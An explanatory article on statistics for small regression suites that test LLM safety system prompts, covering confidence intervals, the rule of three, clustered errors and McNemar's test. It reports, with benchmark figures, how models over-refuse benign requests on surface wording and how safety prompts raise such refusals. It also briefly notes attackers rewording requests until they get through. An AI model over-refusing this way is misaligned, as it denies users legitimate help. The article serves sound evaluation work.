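# Statistical power and noise in small regression suites for safety prompts

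## How teams use a small suite to change a safety prompt

A company that builds a product on a large language model usually steers it with a system prompt, a block of text the model receives before every conversation. The safety prompt is the part that tells the model what to refuse, what to answer and what to handle with care. Teams edit it often, and the more careful ones then rerun a regression suite, a fixed set of test cases, to check that the edit helped and that earlier behavior still holds. Many suites have only a few dozen cases, so their scores are imprecise. If the score rises by three after an edit, the new wording may be better or the rise may be due to chance, and distinguishing the two is a statistical problem.

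Microsoft's *Safety system messages*, a guide for developers, includes a complete safety prompt for a fictional electronics shop's customer service assistant. The assistant must stick to the shop's products and policies, give no legal, medical or financial advice, and never produce hateful, violent or sexually explicit content. It also has a set reply for abusive users. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, publishes a real system prompt. Its section on refusal handling includes an instruction to be cautious with creative or educational content that someone could use to sexualize or groom children.

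Teams like safety prompts because they are quick to change. Lee and Kahng (2025), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, interviewed five people who build products on language models, such as banking chatbots and tools that summarize call-center dialogues. One had considered separate filters but found them too slow, so they put the guardrails in the system prompt to respond quickly to new attacks. Another said their team fixed whatever it could with prompts.

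### The editing loop

Suppose a customer gets the shop's assistant to write something vicious about a neighbor, and somebody on the team spots it in the logs. The team turns the incident into an item, which consists of an input (the customer's message) and a rule for passing (the assistant refuses). Then somebody edits the prompt, perhaps by adding one sentence. The team does a run, collecting one response to each item in the suite, and grades the responses by hand or with a second language model, called a judge. The pass rate is the fraction of items whose responses passed. If it has gone up and nothing important has broken, the team accepts the edit. Otherwise it drops the edit or tries another wording. The new item stays in the suite either way.

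Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, describes much the same cycle in four phases (define, test, diagnose, fix) and puts more weight on why an item failed than on the total. Microsoft's *Safety system message templates* advises developers to add one component at a time and test after each, which makes it easier to see the effect of each sentence. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning the suite automatically whenever the prompt, the model version or the underlying document collection changes. The output text can vary between runs, so runs are compared for broken constraints, such as weakened refusals.

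Commey's experiment shows why the old items need rerunning. He tried five prompt conditions on two small open-weight models from 2024, with 30 cases per task. Stricter instructions about output format improved data-extraction scores on both models. But when he appended generic rules to the user prompt, one model's score on answering from supplied documents with proper citations fell from 26 out of 30 to 9 out of 30. A loss of 17 items is obvious without a statistical test, but a loss or gain of two or three is harder to interpret.

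A fixed suite and written pass rules are already more than many teams have. Lee and Kahng's interviewees often kept their test cases as a list in a shared document, and they usually checked an edit by looking at a handful of outputs. In one team, three developers ran roughly 100 queries over an hour or two and finalized the prompt if the results looked good. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 practitioners and found a similar reliance on informal "vibe checks", which they defend as a reasonable adaptation to unpredictable models.

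### Harmful compliance and over-refusal

A safety prompt can fail because the model helps with a request it should refuse (harmful compliance) or refuses a benign one (over-refusal). Over-refusal often comes from surface wording. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen program because the question contains the word "kill". *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) names XSTest and OR-Bench as the benchmarks for over-refusal, built from requests that sound risky but are harmless in context.

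When a model refuses too often, Microsoft suggests removing constraints and stating explicitly what help the model may give. When it still produces unsafe content, Microsoft suggests tightening the boundaries. An edit that fixes one failure can therefore cause the other, and a single total score may not show this.

*PsychoSafe* (2026) tested a model on XSTest, which has 250 safe requests and 200 unsafe ones. Adding the paper's safety prompt raised refusals of unsafe requests from 59.0% to 78.5%, but it also raised refusals of safe requests from 13.2% to 24.0%. That is 39 more unsafe requests refused and 27 more safe ones. Whether this is a good trade depends on how bad each kind of error is for the product. A team can't judge that from a combined pass rate, which shows only a modest improvement, from 74% (335 of 450) to 77% (347 of 450).

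Safety prompts often seem to change how readily a model refuses more than how well it tells unsafe requests from safe ones. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) measured these two effects separately, testing eight families of system prompt on 13 models with the same benchmark requests. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that stress refusal than under prompts that stress answering, but the effects on telling the requests apart were smaller and less consistent. More explicit rules, and fallback rules such as refusing when in doubt, also made models readier to refuse without reliably making them better at telling the requests apart. The evidence is thinner for the strongest models, since the three proprietary ones answered only 28 to 30 of these requests each. The automated labels also agreed with a human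 rater on just 69% of a checked sample. Still, a team has good reason to distrust a gain on harmful items until it has checked the results on benign ones.

Teams guard against this by testing both directions and reporting them apart. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that a one-sided test set leads to one-sided optimization: if developers only check that a model searches the web when it should, they may end up with one that searches for nearly everything. In its tests on suicide and self-harm, Anthropic gives two separate figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. It responded appropriately to 98.6% of requests with clear risk and refused 0.075% of benign ones. (Those tests ran without the system prompt, so they describe the model alone.)

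### Regression suites and capability tests

Anthropic distinguishes regression tests from capability tests, and a low score means something different in each. Regression tests check whether a system still handles everything it used to. The system should pass them nearly 100% of the time, so a drop suggests that something has broken. Capability tests deliberately start at a low pass rate to give developers something to work toward. Once a system passes most of a capability test, the test's items can move into the regression suite. Descript, a company whose AI agent edits videos, keeps separate suites for the two purposes.

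A safety suite can easily mix old items that pass almost every time with a few recent ones that do not. Teams add an item whenever somebody finds a failure, so the current prompt fails each new item when it is added. A rising total may therefore mean only that the latest reported failures went away. *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026), a research agenda for software engineers, lists two open questions: what counts as a regression when a system's output varies anyway, and how much variation a team should accept.

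### Why suites stay small

Large public benchmarks exist, but teams most want items from their own product, and those are scarce and expensive. An expert has to decide what a good response to the difficult ones would be. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an effort to improve answers to users in mental distress, in which more than 170 clinicians wrote ideal responses, rated outputs or advised. Even so, the experts reached the same verdict only 71% to 77% of the time.

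Many of the relevant failures are also rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a team sampling messages at random would have to read about 250,000 to find 25. Teams instead take test items from incidents, one or two at a time, or invent them. Inventing them is also slow. In Lee and Kahng's user study, participants with a plain prompt editor and ten minutes ended up with about 8 items on average, and those with software that proposed new cases had about 14.

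A small suite is also easier to run often. One of Lee and Kahng's interviewees said human review was feasible about once a month, while prompt edits happen far more often. Commey keeps his suites small so that he can run them on every change, and Anthropic calls 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures a great start.

### An example with 40 items

In this invented example, a team has a suite of 40 items: 25 harmful requests that the model should refuse and 15 benign requests that it should answer. The team edits the safety prompt and runs the suite once with the old wording and once with the new.

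| | New prompt passes | New prompt fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt passes | 32 | 2 | 34 |
| Old prompt fails | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 37 | 3 | 40 |

The old prompt passes 34 of 40 items (85%), and the new one passes 37 (92.5%). Thirty-three of the items don't help the team compare the prompts, since 32 pass under both and 1 fails under both. The net gain of three comes from the other seven items, of which five improve and two get worse.

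Whether the edit is worth making depends on which seven items changed. If all five improvements are harmful requests and both losses are benign ones, the pass rate has risen by 20 percentage points on harmful items and fallen by 13 on benign items. The suite has more harmful items than benign ones, but most products receive overwhelmingly benign traffic. A shop whose customers nearly all ask about warranties might reasonably reject this edit.

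Before that judgment comes the question of whether the edit changed anything. Several other things could produce a gain of three:

- **The choice of items.** These 40 requests stand in for all the requests the team cares about. Another 40, equally suitable, might have shown no gain. This is item-sampling noise.
- **Variation between runs.** A model usually picks its words partly at random, so the old prompt might pass 34 items today and 36 tomorrow. Commey notes that outputs can differ slightly even with the randomness setting at zero, because of hardware arithmetic and the way servers group requests. This is run-to-run noise.
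- **Grading.** Suppose the model declines a request but lets slip half of the harmful answer. One grader passes that response and another fails it, and a judge may do either. This is label noise.

The team's own procedure can also add to the gain. If the team wrote a dozen drafts and kept the one with the highest score, luck probably accounts for part of that score. The model may also have changed between the two runs, in which case the new score reflects a new model as well as a new prompt. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) point out in *(why) is my prompt getting worse?* that providers often update their models silently.

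### Terms for weighing the result

Statisticians start from the null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no real difference. Here it means that the old and new prompts would do equally well on requests of this kind and the gain of three is chance. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. A small p-value, by convention below 0.05, counts as evidence against the null hypothesis. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the edit did nothing. A large p-value doesn't prove that the prompts are equal, especially with only 40 items.

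A team can go wrong in two ways at this point. In a false positive, it concludes that the edit made a difference when it made none. In a false negative, the edit made a real difference, good or bad, and the team misses it. (Work on over-refusal also uses "false positive" for the refusal of a safe request, which is an error by the model. Here the term always means an error in the team's conclusion.)

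Extensive testing can still miss a regression. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding tool, to make the model less wordy. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. After users complained about quality, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, found a 3% drop on one of them, and reverted the prompt four days after release. The prompt was for coding rather than safety, but the testing loop was the same. The original tests may have had too few cases to detect the drop, or they may not have covered the affected behavior at all. Adding more cases of the same kind would solve only the first problem.

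A confidence interval is a range around a measured value that allows for chance. The team can calculate a 95% interval around the new prompt's 92.5% pass rate. If it repeated the calculation on many fresh suites of 40 items, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true pass rate. The interval accounts only for the sources of chance included in the calculation. If the judge wrongly passes a certain type of response every time, the whole interval will be shifted upward.

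## Confidence intervals for a pass rate on few items

The best-known formula for a 95% confidence interval, applied to 37 passes out of 40, gives a range from 84% to just over 100%, which is impossible for a pass rate. The formula works well with thousands of items but badly with a few dozen, especially when nearly all of them pass, as they usually do in a regression suite. Other formulas work better in these cases and are about as easy to use.

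### The standard error and the Wald interval

Imagine a large population of requests like those in the suite, and let p be the share of them that the prompt would pass. An item drawn at random scores 1 (a pass) with probability p and 0 otherwise. The variance of that score, meaning its average squared distance from the mean, works out to p(1 − p). If the items are independent, their variances add up, so the number of passes among n items has variance np(1 − p). The pass rate is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root is the standard error, roughly the typical gap between a measured pass rate and the true one:

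SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Because p is unknown, people substitute the measured pass rate. This gives √(0.925 × 0.075/40), or 4.2 percentage points, for the new prompt and 5.6 points for the old prompt, which had 34 passes.

By the Central Limit Theorem, the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, even when each score is only zero or one. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its center, so the 95% confidence interval, called the Wald interval, is the measured pass rate plus or minus 1.96 × SE. It runs from 73.9% to 96.1% for the old prompt and from 84.3% to 100.7% for the new one.

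AI developers often plot error bars that extend one standard error on each side. Ian Arawjo, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, objects to this in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. Such a bar has only about a 68% chance of containing the true value, but readers tend to assume it almost certainly does. For the new prompt, it would run from 88% to 97%, about half the width of the 95% interval.

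The impossible upper limit is one sign that the Wald interval is unreliable near 100%. The estimated standard error shrinks as the measured pass rate approaches 100%, and it is zero when every item passes. If the true pass rate is 95%, a suite of 40 items has no failures about 13% of the time, and the interval is then a single point at 100%, which excludes the true rate. Across all possible results, the interval contains the true rate only about 87% of the time. This percentage is the interval's coverage, which should be 95% for a 95% interval.

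The Wald interval's coverage also varies erratically as the number of items and the true pass rate change. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, called it "chaotic" and warned that the usual textbook rules for when the interval is safe cannot be trusted.

### The Wilson interval

Edwin Wilson published a better interval in 1927. The Wald method computes the standard error once, at the measured pass rate. Wilson's method goes through the candidate values of p and computes the standard error afresh at each one. It keeps every candidate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the measured rate. A true rate of 97%, for example, stays in if 37 out of 40 would be an unremarkable result for a prompt with that rate. Squaring the condition gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the limits of the interval. With x passes out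 of n items and z = 1.96, they are:

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)

For the new prompt, x is 37 and n is 40. The first part is 38.92/43.84, or 88.8%, and the second is 0.0447 × √3.74, or 8.6 points, so the interval runs from 80.1% to 97.4%. The same steps for the old prompt give 81.9% plus or minus 11.0 points, or 70.9% to 92.9%.

The Wilson formula acts as if the suite had z²/2, or about 1.9, extra passes and the same number of extra failures, which moves the center of the interval from the measured pass rate toward 50%. This also keeps the interval from shrinking to zero width when every item passes. In the case above, with a true pass rate of 95% and 40 items, the Wilson interval contains the true rate 95% of the time.

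The old prompt's true pass rate could plausibly be from 71% to 93%, and the new one's from 80% to 97%. The overlap between these intervals doesn't show whether the edit helped. Both prompts ran on the same 40 items, so if those items happened to be easy, both pass rates would be too high, and an interval for the difference has to account for that.

### Exact and Bayesian intervals

The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called the exact interval, uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of passes, instead of the normal approximation. Its lower limit is the pass rate at which 37 or more passes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which 37 or fewer would happen that rarely. The resulting interval is 79.6% to 98.4%.

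The exact interval guarantees coverage of at least 95% whatever the true rate, and some regulators require it for that reason. Its coverage is often well above 95%, which makes it wider than necessary. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, calculated that it is wider than Wilson's interval by about 1/n on average, which is 2.5 percentage points for 40 items and negligible for 4,000.

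A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which pass rates seemed plausible before the test. The simplest prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After 37 passes and 3 failures, the updated distribution (the posterior) is a beta distribution with parameters 38 and 4, one more than each count. Cutting 2.5% of the probability off each end leaves a 95% interval of 80.1% to 97.3%. A popular alternative, the Jeffreys interval, adds one half to each count instead of one.

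| Method | Old prompt, 34 of 40 | New prompt, 37 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 73.9% to 96.1% | 84.3% to 100.7% |
| Wilson | 70.9% to 92.9% | 80.1% to 97.4% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 70.2% to 94.3% | 79.6% to 98.4% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 70.8% to 92.8% | 80.1% to 97.3% |

The Bayesian and Wilson limits nearly coincide, but they have different meanings. The Bayesian range, called a credible interval, has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, given the prior. The Wilson range is a confidence interval, so the 95% describes how often intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate over many repetitions. People often read confidence intervals as credible intervals, but the mistake does little harm when the limits are this close.

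The posterior also gives the probability that the true pass rate exceeds a threshold, which a confidence interval can't. If the team wants a pass rate above 90% before release, the new prompt has about a 60% chance of meeting that bar under the uniform prior, which is probably lower than a team would guess from the observed 92.5%.

All of these ranges are wide, and a better interval formula can't make them narrow. A team that expects a pass rate of about 92.5% needs 126 items to get an exact interval 10 percentage points wide, according to Thulin's sample-size formula.

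### When nothing fails

Suppose that the five items fixed by the new prompt are all harmful requests, and that its three remaining failures are all benign ones. The new prompt then refuses all 25 harmful requests, and someone on the team will want to report that the rate of harmful compliance is zero.

Let f be the true failure rate. The chance that n independent items all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. A large f makes a clean run very unlikely, so the team can look for the value of f at which a clean run would happen just 5% of the time. Setting (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving gives the upper bound:

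f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no failures in 40 items, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 7.2%. A prompt that fails one request in 14 would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. For the 25 harmful requests alone, the bound is 11.3%.

When all n items pass, the rule of three approximates the 95% upper bound on the failure rate as 3/n. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, which makes 0.05^(1/n) close to 1 − 3/n. For 40 items the rule gives 7.5%, which is slightly too high but easy to calculate. The bound falls slowly as n grows, so a team needs about 300 clean results to put the failure rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to put it below 0.1%.

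Statistical software may report 8.8% for the same 40 items. That is the upper end of a two-sided exact interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error on that side. The one-sided bound suits a safety check better because the concern is only how high the failure rate could be.

### The case for the Central Limit Theorem, and the evidence against it on small suites

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, made the best-known case for the simple approach. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted evaluators to treat a test as an experiment and to report a standard error and a question count next to each score. He recommended computing the standard error from the Central Limit Theorem, because it applies to any score with finite variance, including partial credit, provided there are many questions. He also considered bootstrapping unnecessary for ordinary averages. (A bootstrap draws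 thousands of imitation suites from the real one, with replacement, and measures how much the score varies among them.)

That proviso about many questions matters here. The tests in Miller's opening example have 5,000, 2,500 and 164 questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) accepted that the theorem works on benchmarks with thousands of questions but objected to its use on small, specialized ones. In their simulations, where true pass rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, nominal 95% intervals based on the theorem covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions. An earlier calculation for 20 observations, in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), gave average coverage of 85.1% for Wald intervals and 95.3% for Wilson intervals.

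The most useful figures for a team with a few dozen items come from Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. He fixed 12 true pass rates between 2% and 98% and generated 2,000 artificial suites for each combination of pass rate and suite size. Then he computed a 95% interval by each method and counted how often it contained the true rate. Averaged over the pass rates, the coverage was:

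| Items | Wald | Bootstrap | Wilson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 69.4% | 95.6% | 96.3% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 79.7% | 95.9% | 95.0% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 87.8% | 95.2% | 94.7% |
| 80 | 90.1% | 90.4% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 94.6% | 95.1% |

Coverage of the exact intervals averaged 97.6% and was at least 95% for every combination. They were about two points wider than Wilson intervals. Wald coverage was 17% in the worst combination.

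These averages depend on the pass rates included, and seven of Arawjo's 12 lie within ten points of 0% or 100%, where the Wald interval does worst. When he instead drew small samples from real benchmark results, Wald coverage was 85% at 15 items and 95% at 100. But models pass nearly every item in a mature safety suite, so the artificial cases probably resemble such a suite more closely than the benchmark results do.

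The bootstrap fails for much the same reason as the Wald interval. If all 40 items pass, every resampled suite passes too, and the interval has zero width. If three fail, any failures in the resampled suites are copies of those three. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. That cutoff is somewhat cautious, since bootstrap intervals had already reached about 95% coverage by 80 items on the real pass/fail data, but they offer a small suite no advantage over Wilson's formula.

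His software package, evalstats, reports no statistics below 15 items. He describes that floor as only loosely informed by the simulations, and Wilson coverage was still fine at 15. The more practical objection to such small groups is that their intervals are wide. The example suite has exactly 15 benign requests. If the assistant answers 12 of them under the new prompt, the Wilson interval runs from 55% to 93%, which is consistent with an assistant that refuses nearly half of all benign requests or one that seldom refuses them.

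On this evidence, the Wilson interval is a sensible default for a pass rate on a few dozen items. Arawjo also recommends it, and Brown and colleagues had earlier recommended either Wilson or Jeffreys for small samples. The exact interval suits a team that would rather overstate its uncertainty than risk understating it.

### Paraphrases and other related items

All the formulas so far assume independent items, but safety suites often violate that assumption. After an incident, a team may add ten paraphrases of the attack that got through. A prompt that stops one of them will probably stop most of the others, so the ten items may carry little more information than one.

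For related items, the variance of the total includes an extra term for each pair that tends to pass or fail together. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that estimates these terms from the scores:

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + S/n²)

S is the sum of one product for each ordered pair of different items in the same group. Each product multiplies the two items' signed differences from the overall pass rate. If the items in a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the standard error barely changes. If they always agree, each group counts as one observation.

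Suppose the five items that the old prompt fails and the new one passes are five wordings of a single attack, and the other 35 items are unrelated. Under the old prompt, each of the five scores is 0.85 below the pass rate. The five items form 20 ordered pairs, so S is 20 × 0.85², or 14.45, and the standard error rises from 5.6 to 11.1 points. The five gains also show that the new prompt fixed only one attack, not five.

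Under the new prompt all five wordings pass. Each score is only 0.075 above the pass rate, so the standard error stays at about 4.2 points, even though the wordings are as closely related as before. The formula accounts for that relationship only through agreement in the scores, and five passes barely change the standard error when 37 items in the suite pass. The formula is therefore unreliable when a suite contains few groups.

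On large benchmarks the correction works better, and it can be big. Miller computed both kinds of standard error from Anthropic models' results on three tests:

- **DROP**, which asks many questions about each of 588 passages: 1.34 points with clustering against 0.44 without, a ratio of 3.05.
- **MGSM**, which consists of 250 math problems in ten languages each: 1.62 against 0.86, a ratio of 1.88.
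- **RACE-H**, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage: 0.51 against 0.46, a ratio of 1.10.

Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so a ratio of 3.05 means that DROP's 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. Of the three, MGSM is the closest to a suite of paraphrases, because it repeats each problem in different words.

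For planning, survey statisticians use a simpler formula, the design effect. If each group has m items and the correlation between two items in a group is ρ, grouping multiplies the variance of the pass rate by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured ρ on two benchmarks and found about 0.74 for math problems generated from the same template and about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same code repository. A suite of eight attacks in five wordings each has 40 items, which would be worth about 10 independent items at the higher value and about 35 at the lower. Neither benchmark contains attack prompts, but paraphrases of one attack look more like problems from one template, so the higher value seems the safer guess.

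In his experiment with the math problems, Qiu kept the number of problems at 100 and varied the number of templates. With 100 templates, the score's standard deviation across repeated draws was 2.7 points. With ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals covered the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised the coverage to 85%. Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered standard errors gave too little coverage on small tests, and that only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every test size.

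Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results and multiplies the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect, which brought coverage back to 93–98%. A team without earlier results can average the results for each attack's paraphrases and treat attacks, rather than items, as the sample. Writing more paraphrases helps very little. In Qiu's data, going from five problems per template to ten reduced the standard deviation by about 2%, so a team with time to write 20 more items should look for new attacks.

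### Where the items came from

A confidence interval describes a population properly only if the items are a random sample from it. Miller assumes that a test's questions come at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population, which is a reasonable starting point for the mathematics. For a safety suite, the team should check whether it can name the population and whether every request in it could have been selected.

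The items in a regression suite are usually not a representative sample. Items taken from incidents overstate how often the prompt in use at the time fails in general, and the suite can't include attacks that nobody has noticed. When Qiu drew 40 programming tasks from a few repositories, each equally likely to be chosen, the average score was 3 to 4 points below the score on the full benchmark. When he drew all 40 from one repository, only three of the 12 repositories were large enough to be chosen, and no reweighting could represent the other nine. A confidence interval doesn't account for this kind of error, and adding more items from the same sources doesn't reduce it.

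The pass rate also depends on the mix of items. In the case where the new prompt refuses all 25 harmful requests and answers 12 of the 15 benign ones, the old prompt refuses 20 and answers 14. The new prompt therefore scores higher on the suite, 92.5% to 85%. But if one request in 100 is harmful in real use and the benign items are typical of benign traffic (they are usually harder), the old prompt handles 93% of real requests correctly and the new one 80%. An interval around 92.5% would describe a population in which five out of eight requests are harmful.

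A team can partly fix this by drawing benign items at random from its logs, removing private details and computing an interval for those items alone. That interval then applies to actual benign traffic over the period the logs cover. Harmful requests are often too rare to sample this way, so most of them will still be hand-picked.

If a team wants to know how much the score would vary between different sets of 40 items hand-picked by the same procedure, the interval gives a rough idea. It is rough because people who pick items for variety don't choose at random. Their suites may agree more closely than random ones would, and may all miss the same attacks.

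If the 40 items are instead the complete list of behaviors that must keep working, there is no larger population and so no item-sampling noise, although grading errors and variation between runs remain. Likewise, in survey statistics, sampling error shrinks as the sample includes more of a finite population and reaches zero when it includes all of it. The new prompt passed 37 of the 40 items in this run, and the other three required behaviors need attention.

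The 7% bound for a clean run of 40 items applies only to requests drawn the same way as the items. An attacker who keeps rewording a request until it works is searching for failures, and can succeed far more than 7% of the time against a prompt that meets the bound.

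## Comparing two prompts on the same items

Two prompts can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap. Suppose the old prompt passes 31 of the 40 items, and the new one passes the same 31 plus six more. The Wilson intervals are 62% to 88% and 80% to 97%, which overlap by about eight points. But all six items that changed went from fail to pass. If each change were as likely to be a loss as a gain, all six would go the same way only about 3% of the time.

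Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is a poor test of significance, partly because of how standard errors combine. If two independent pass rates each have standard error s, their 95% intervals stop overlapping when the rates are 2 × 1.96s, or 3.92s, apart. But the standard error of the difference is √(s² + s²), or 1.41s, so any difference between 2.77s and 3.92s is significant at the 5% level even though the intervals overlap. Bars of one standard error mislead in the other direction, because they separate at 2s, before the difference is significant. Arawjo says that reading overlapping bars by eye "does not answer the question" of which condition is better.

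The other part is that two separate intervals ignore the pairing of results on the same items.

### The variance of a paired difference

Score every item 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure under each prompt, then subtract the old score from the new. The result is +1 for a gain, −1 for a loss and 0 for no change. The average of these differences is the change in pass rate, here 3/40 or 7.5 percentage points. Its precision depends on the variance of the differences:

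Var(new − old) = Var(new) + Var(old) − 2 Cov(new, old)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive when the two prompts tend to pass and fail the same items. For pass/fail scores, it equals the share of items that both prompts pass minus the product of the two pass rates. In the example, this is 0.8 − 0.925 × 0.85 = 0.01375. The variances are 0.0694 for the new prompt and 0.1275 for the old one, so the variance of the difference is 0.1694. Dividing by 40 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 6.5 points. Leaving out the covariance would give 7.0 points.

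A team can get the same figure from the counts. With b gains and c losses among n items:

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Pairing helps very little here because the two prompts mostly fail different items. The old one fails six and the new one fails three, but only one item fails under both, and the correlation between the scores is just 0.15. If the new prompt had failed three of the old prompt's six items and nothing else, the totals would still be 34 and 37, but the correlation would be 0.68 and the standard error 4.2 points. The team therefore has to keep the result for each item, because the two totals aren't enough to judge an edit.

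When the pass rates are equal, a correlation of ρ removes a fraction ρ of the variance. Miller calls this reduction "free" because it requires no extra questions. (His worked example gives a reduction of one third for a correlation of 0.5, but his formula gives one half.) Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared five open-weight models on four public benchmarks. Correlations among the seven closest pairs ranged from 0.46 to 0.81, and over all 40 comparisons an unpaired analysis needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. Two wordings of a safety prompt on one model have more in common than two different models do, so their correlation may well be higher, though random variation between runs will lower it.

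Paraphrases cause the same problem for differences as for single pass rates. If the five gains are all on rewordings of one attack, Miller's clustered formula for paired differences raises the standard error from 6.5 to 12.2 points. Edits to a safety prompt usually target one kind of request, so their effects are likely to be clustered like this.

### McNemar's test

The standard test for paired pass/fail results dates from 1947 and carries the name of the psychologist Quinn McNemar. Its exact version needs no approximation, and a team can do it by hand:

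1. Set aside the 33 items that had the same result under both prompts. That leaves the seven discordant items, which one prompt passes and the other fails.
2. Assume the null hypothesis that the prompts are equally good. Each discordant item is then as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin.
3. Count the possible outcomes. Seven tosses can come out in 128 equally likely ways, of which 21 have five gains, 7 have six and 1 has seven. So 29 of the 128 have at least five gains.
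4. Double the count, because five losses and two gains would have been just as surprising. The two-sided p-value is 58/128, or about 0.45.

If the edit made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur almost half the time, so the gain of three is very weak evidence that the new prompt is better.

In Kotawala's data from MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions, two neighboring models near the top of the ranking differed by 0.10 points, and another two by 0.08. The first pair disagreed on only 52 questions, split 32 to 20, for an exact p-value of 0.13. The second pair disagreed on 2,888, split 1,449 to 1,439, for a p-value of 0.87. The gaps are nearly the same size, but the first is much harder to attribute to chance because it comes from far fewer discordant items.

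The coin-toss argument fails if the team chose items because the old prompt failed on them. If two prompts each let through a different 10% of attacks, a suite filled with the old prompt's failures would show many gains and hardly any losses for the new one, even though the prompts are equally good. Those items are useful for checking whether an edit fixed the failures, but they shouldn't count in a test of whether the new prompt is better overall.

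### The mid-p adjustment

With seven discordant items, the exact test has only four possible p-values: 0.016 for a 7–0 split, 0.125 for 6–1, 0.45 for 5–2 and 1 for 4–3. Only a 7–0 split falls below 0.05, so the actual risk of a false positive is 1.6%. The test is therefore stricter than the 5% the team meant to accept, which makes it less likely to detect real changes.

The mid-p version counts half the probability of the observed split, plus all the probability of more extreme ones. To calculate it, the team subtracts the probability of the observed result from the two-sided p-value. Exactly five gains in seven has probability 21/128, so the mid-p value is 58/128 − 21/128 = 37/128, or about 0.29. For an even split, the mid-p value is 1 minus half the probability of that split. When there is no real difference, mid-p values average exactly one half, as p-values from continuous measurements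 do, while exact p-values average more than one half.

The mid-p adjustment doesn't make the result in the example significant, but it can do so for other data. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) discusses a study of 21 children tested for oversensitive airways before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children developed the condition and one lost it. The exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p value is 0.039, so only the mid-p test is significant at the 0.05 level.

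Software may also offer a large-sample version, which divides b − c by √(b + c) and compares the result with a normal distribution. In the example, this gives a p-value of 0.26. A variant with a continuity correction, which is designed to approximate the exact test, gives 0.45.

### How many items have to change

The strongest possible result is for every changed item to improve. With k changed items, the exact p-value is then 2 × (1/2)ᵏ and the mid-p value is half that. Five gains and no losses give an exact p-value of 0.0625, just above the threshold, and six give 0.031. For the mid-p test, four gains give 0.0625 and five give 0.031. Each loss raises the requirement by two:

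| Losses | Gains needed, exact test | Gains needed, mid-p test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 |

Gains can come only from items that the old prompt fails, so a suite with fewer than five failing items can't show a significant improvement by either test, however good the new prompt is. The example has six failing items, and the new prompt has to fix at least five of them and break nothing to pass the mid-p test. If it breaks two items, it needs nine gains to pass, which is more than the six possible.

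The large-sample version is more lenient and gives a p-value of 0.046 for four gains and no losses. That value is hard to trust, since four fair coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight (0.125). A one-sided test would also lower the requirement by one item, but it is suitable only if the team decided in advance to treat a loss the same as no change. Few teams could defend that choice for a safety prompt.

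The limit applies only to improvements. The old prompt passes 34 items, and the new one could fail any of them, so the suite has plenty of room to show that an edit made things worse, which is the purpose of a regression suite. A team that wants evidence of improvement needs items that the current prompt is likely to fail often, chosen without looking at its results on those items.

### An interval for the difference

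The team can't tell from a p-value of 0.29 or 0.45 how large the change could be. The simplest confidence interval for it is the measured difference plus or minus 1.96 paired standard errors, which runs from −5.3 to +20.3 points. Its weakness, as with other Wald intervals, is that it shrinks to zero width when no items change.

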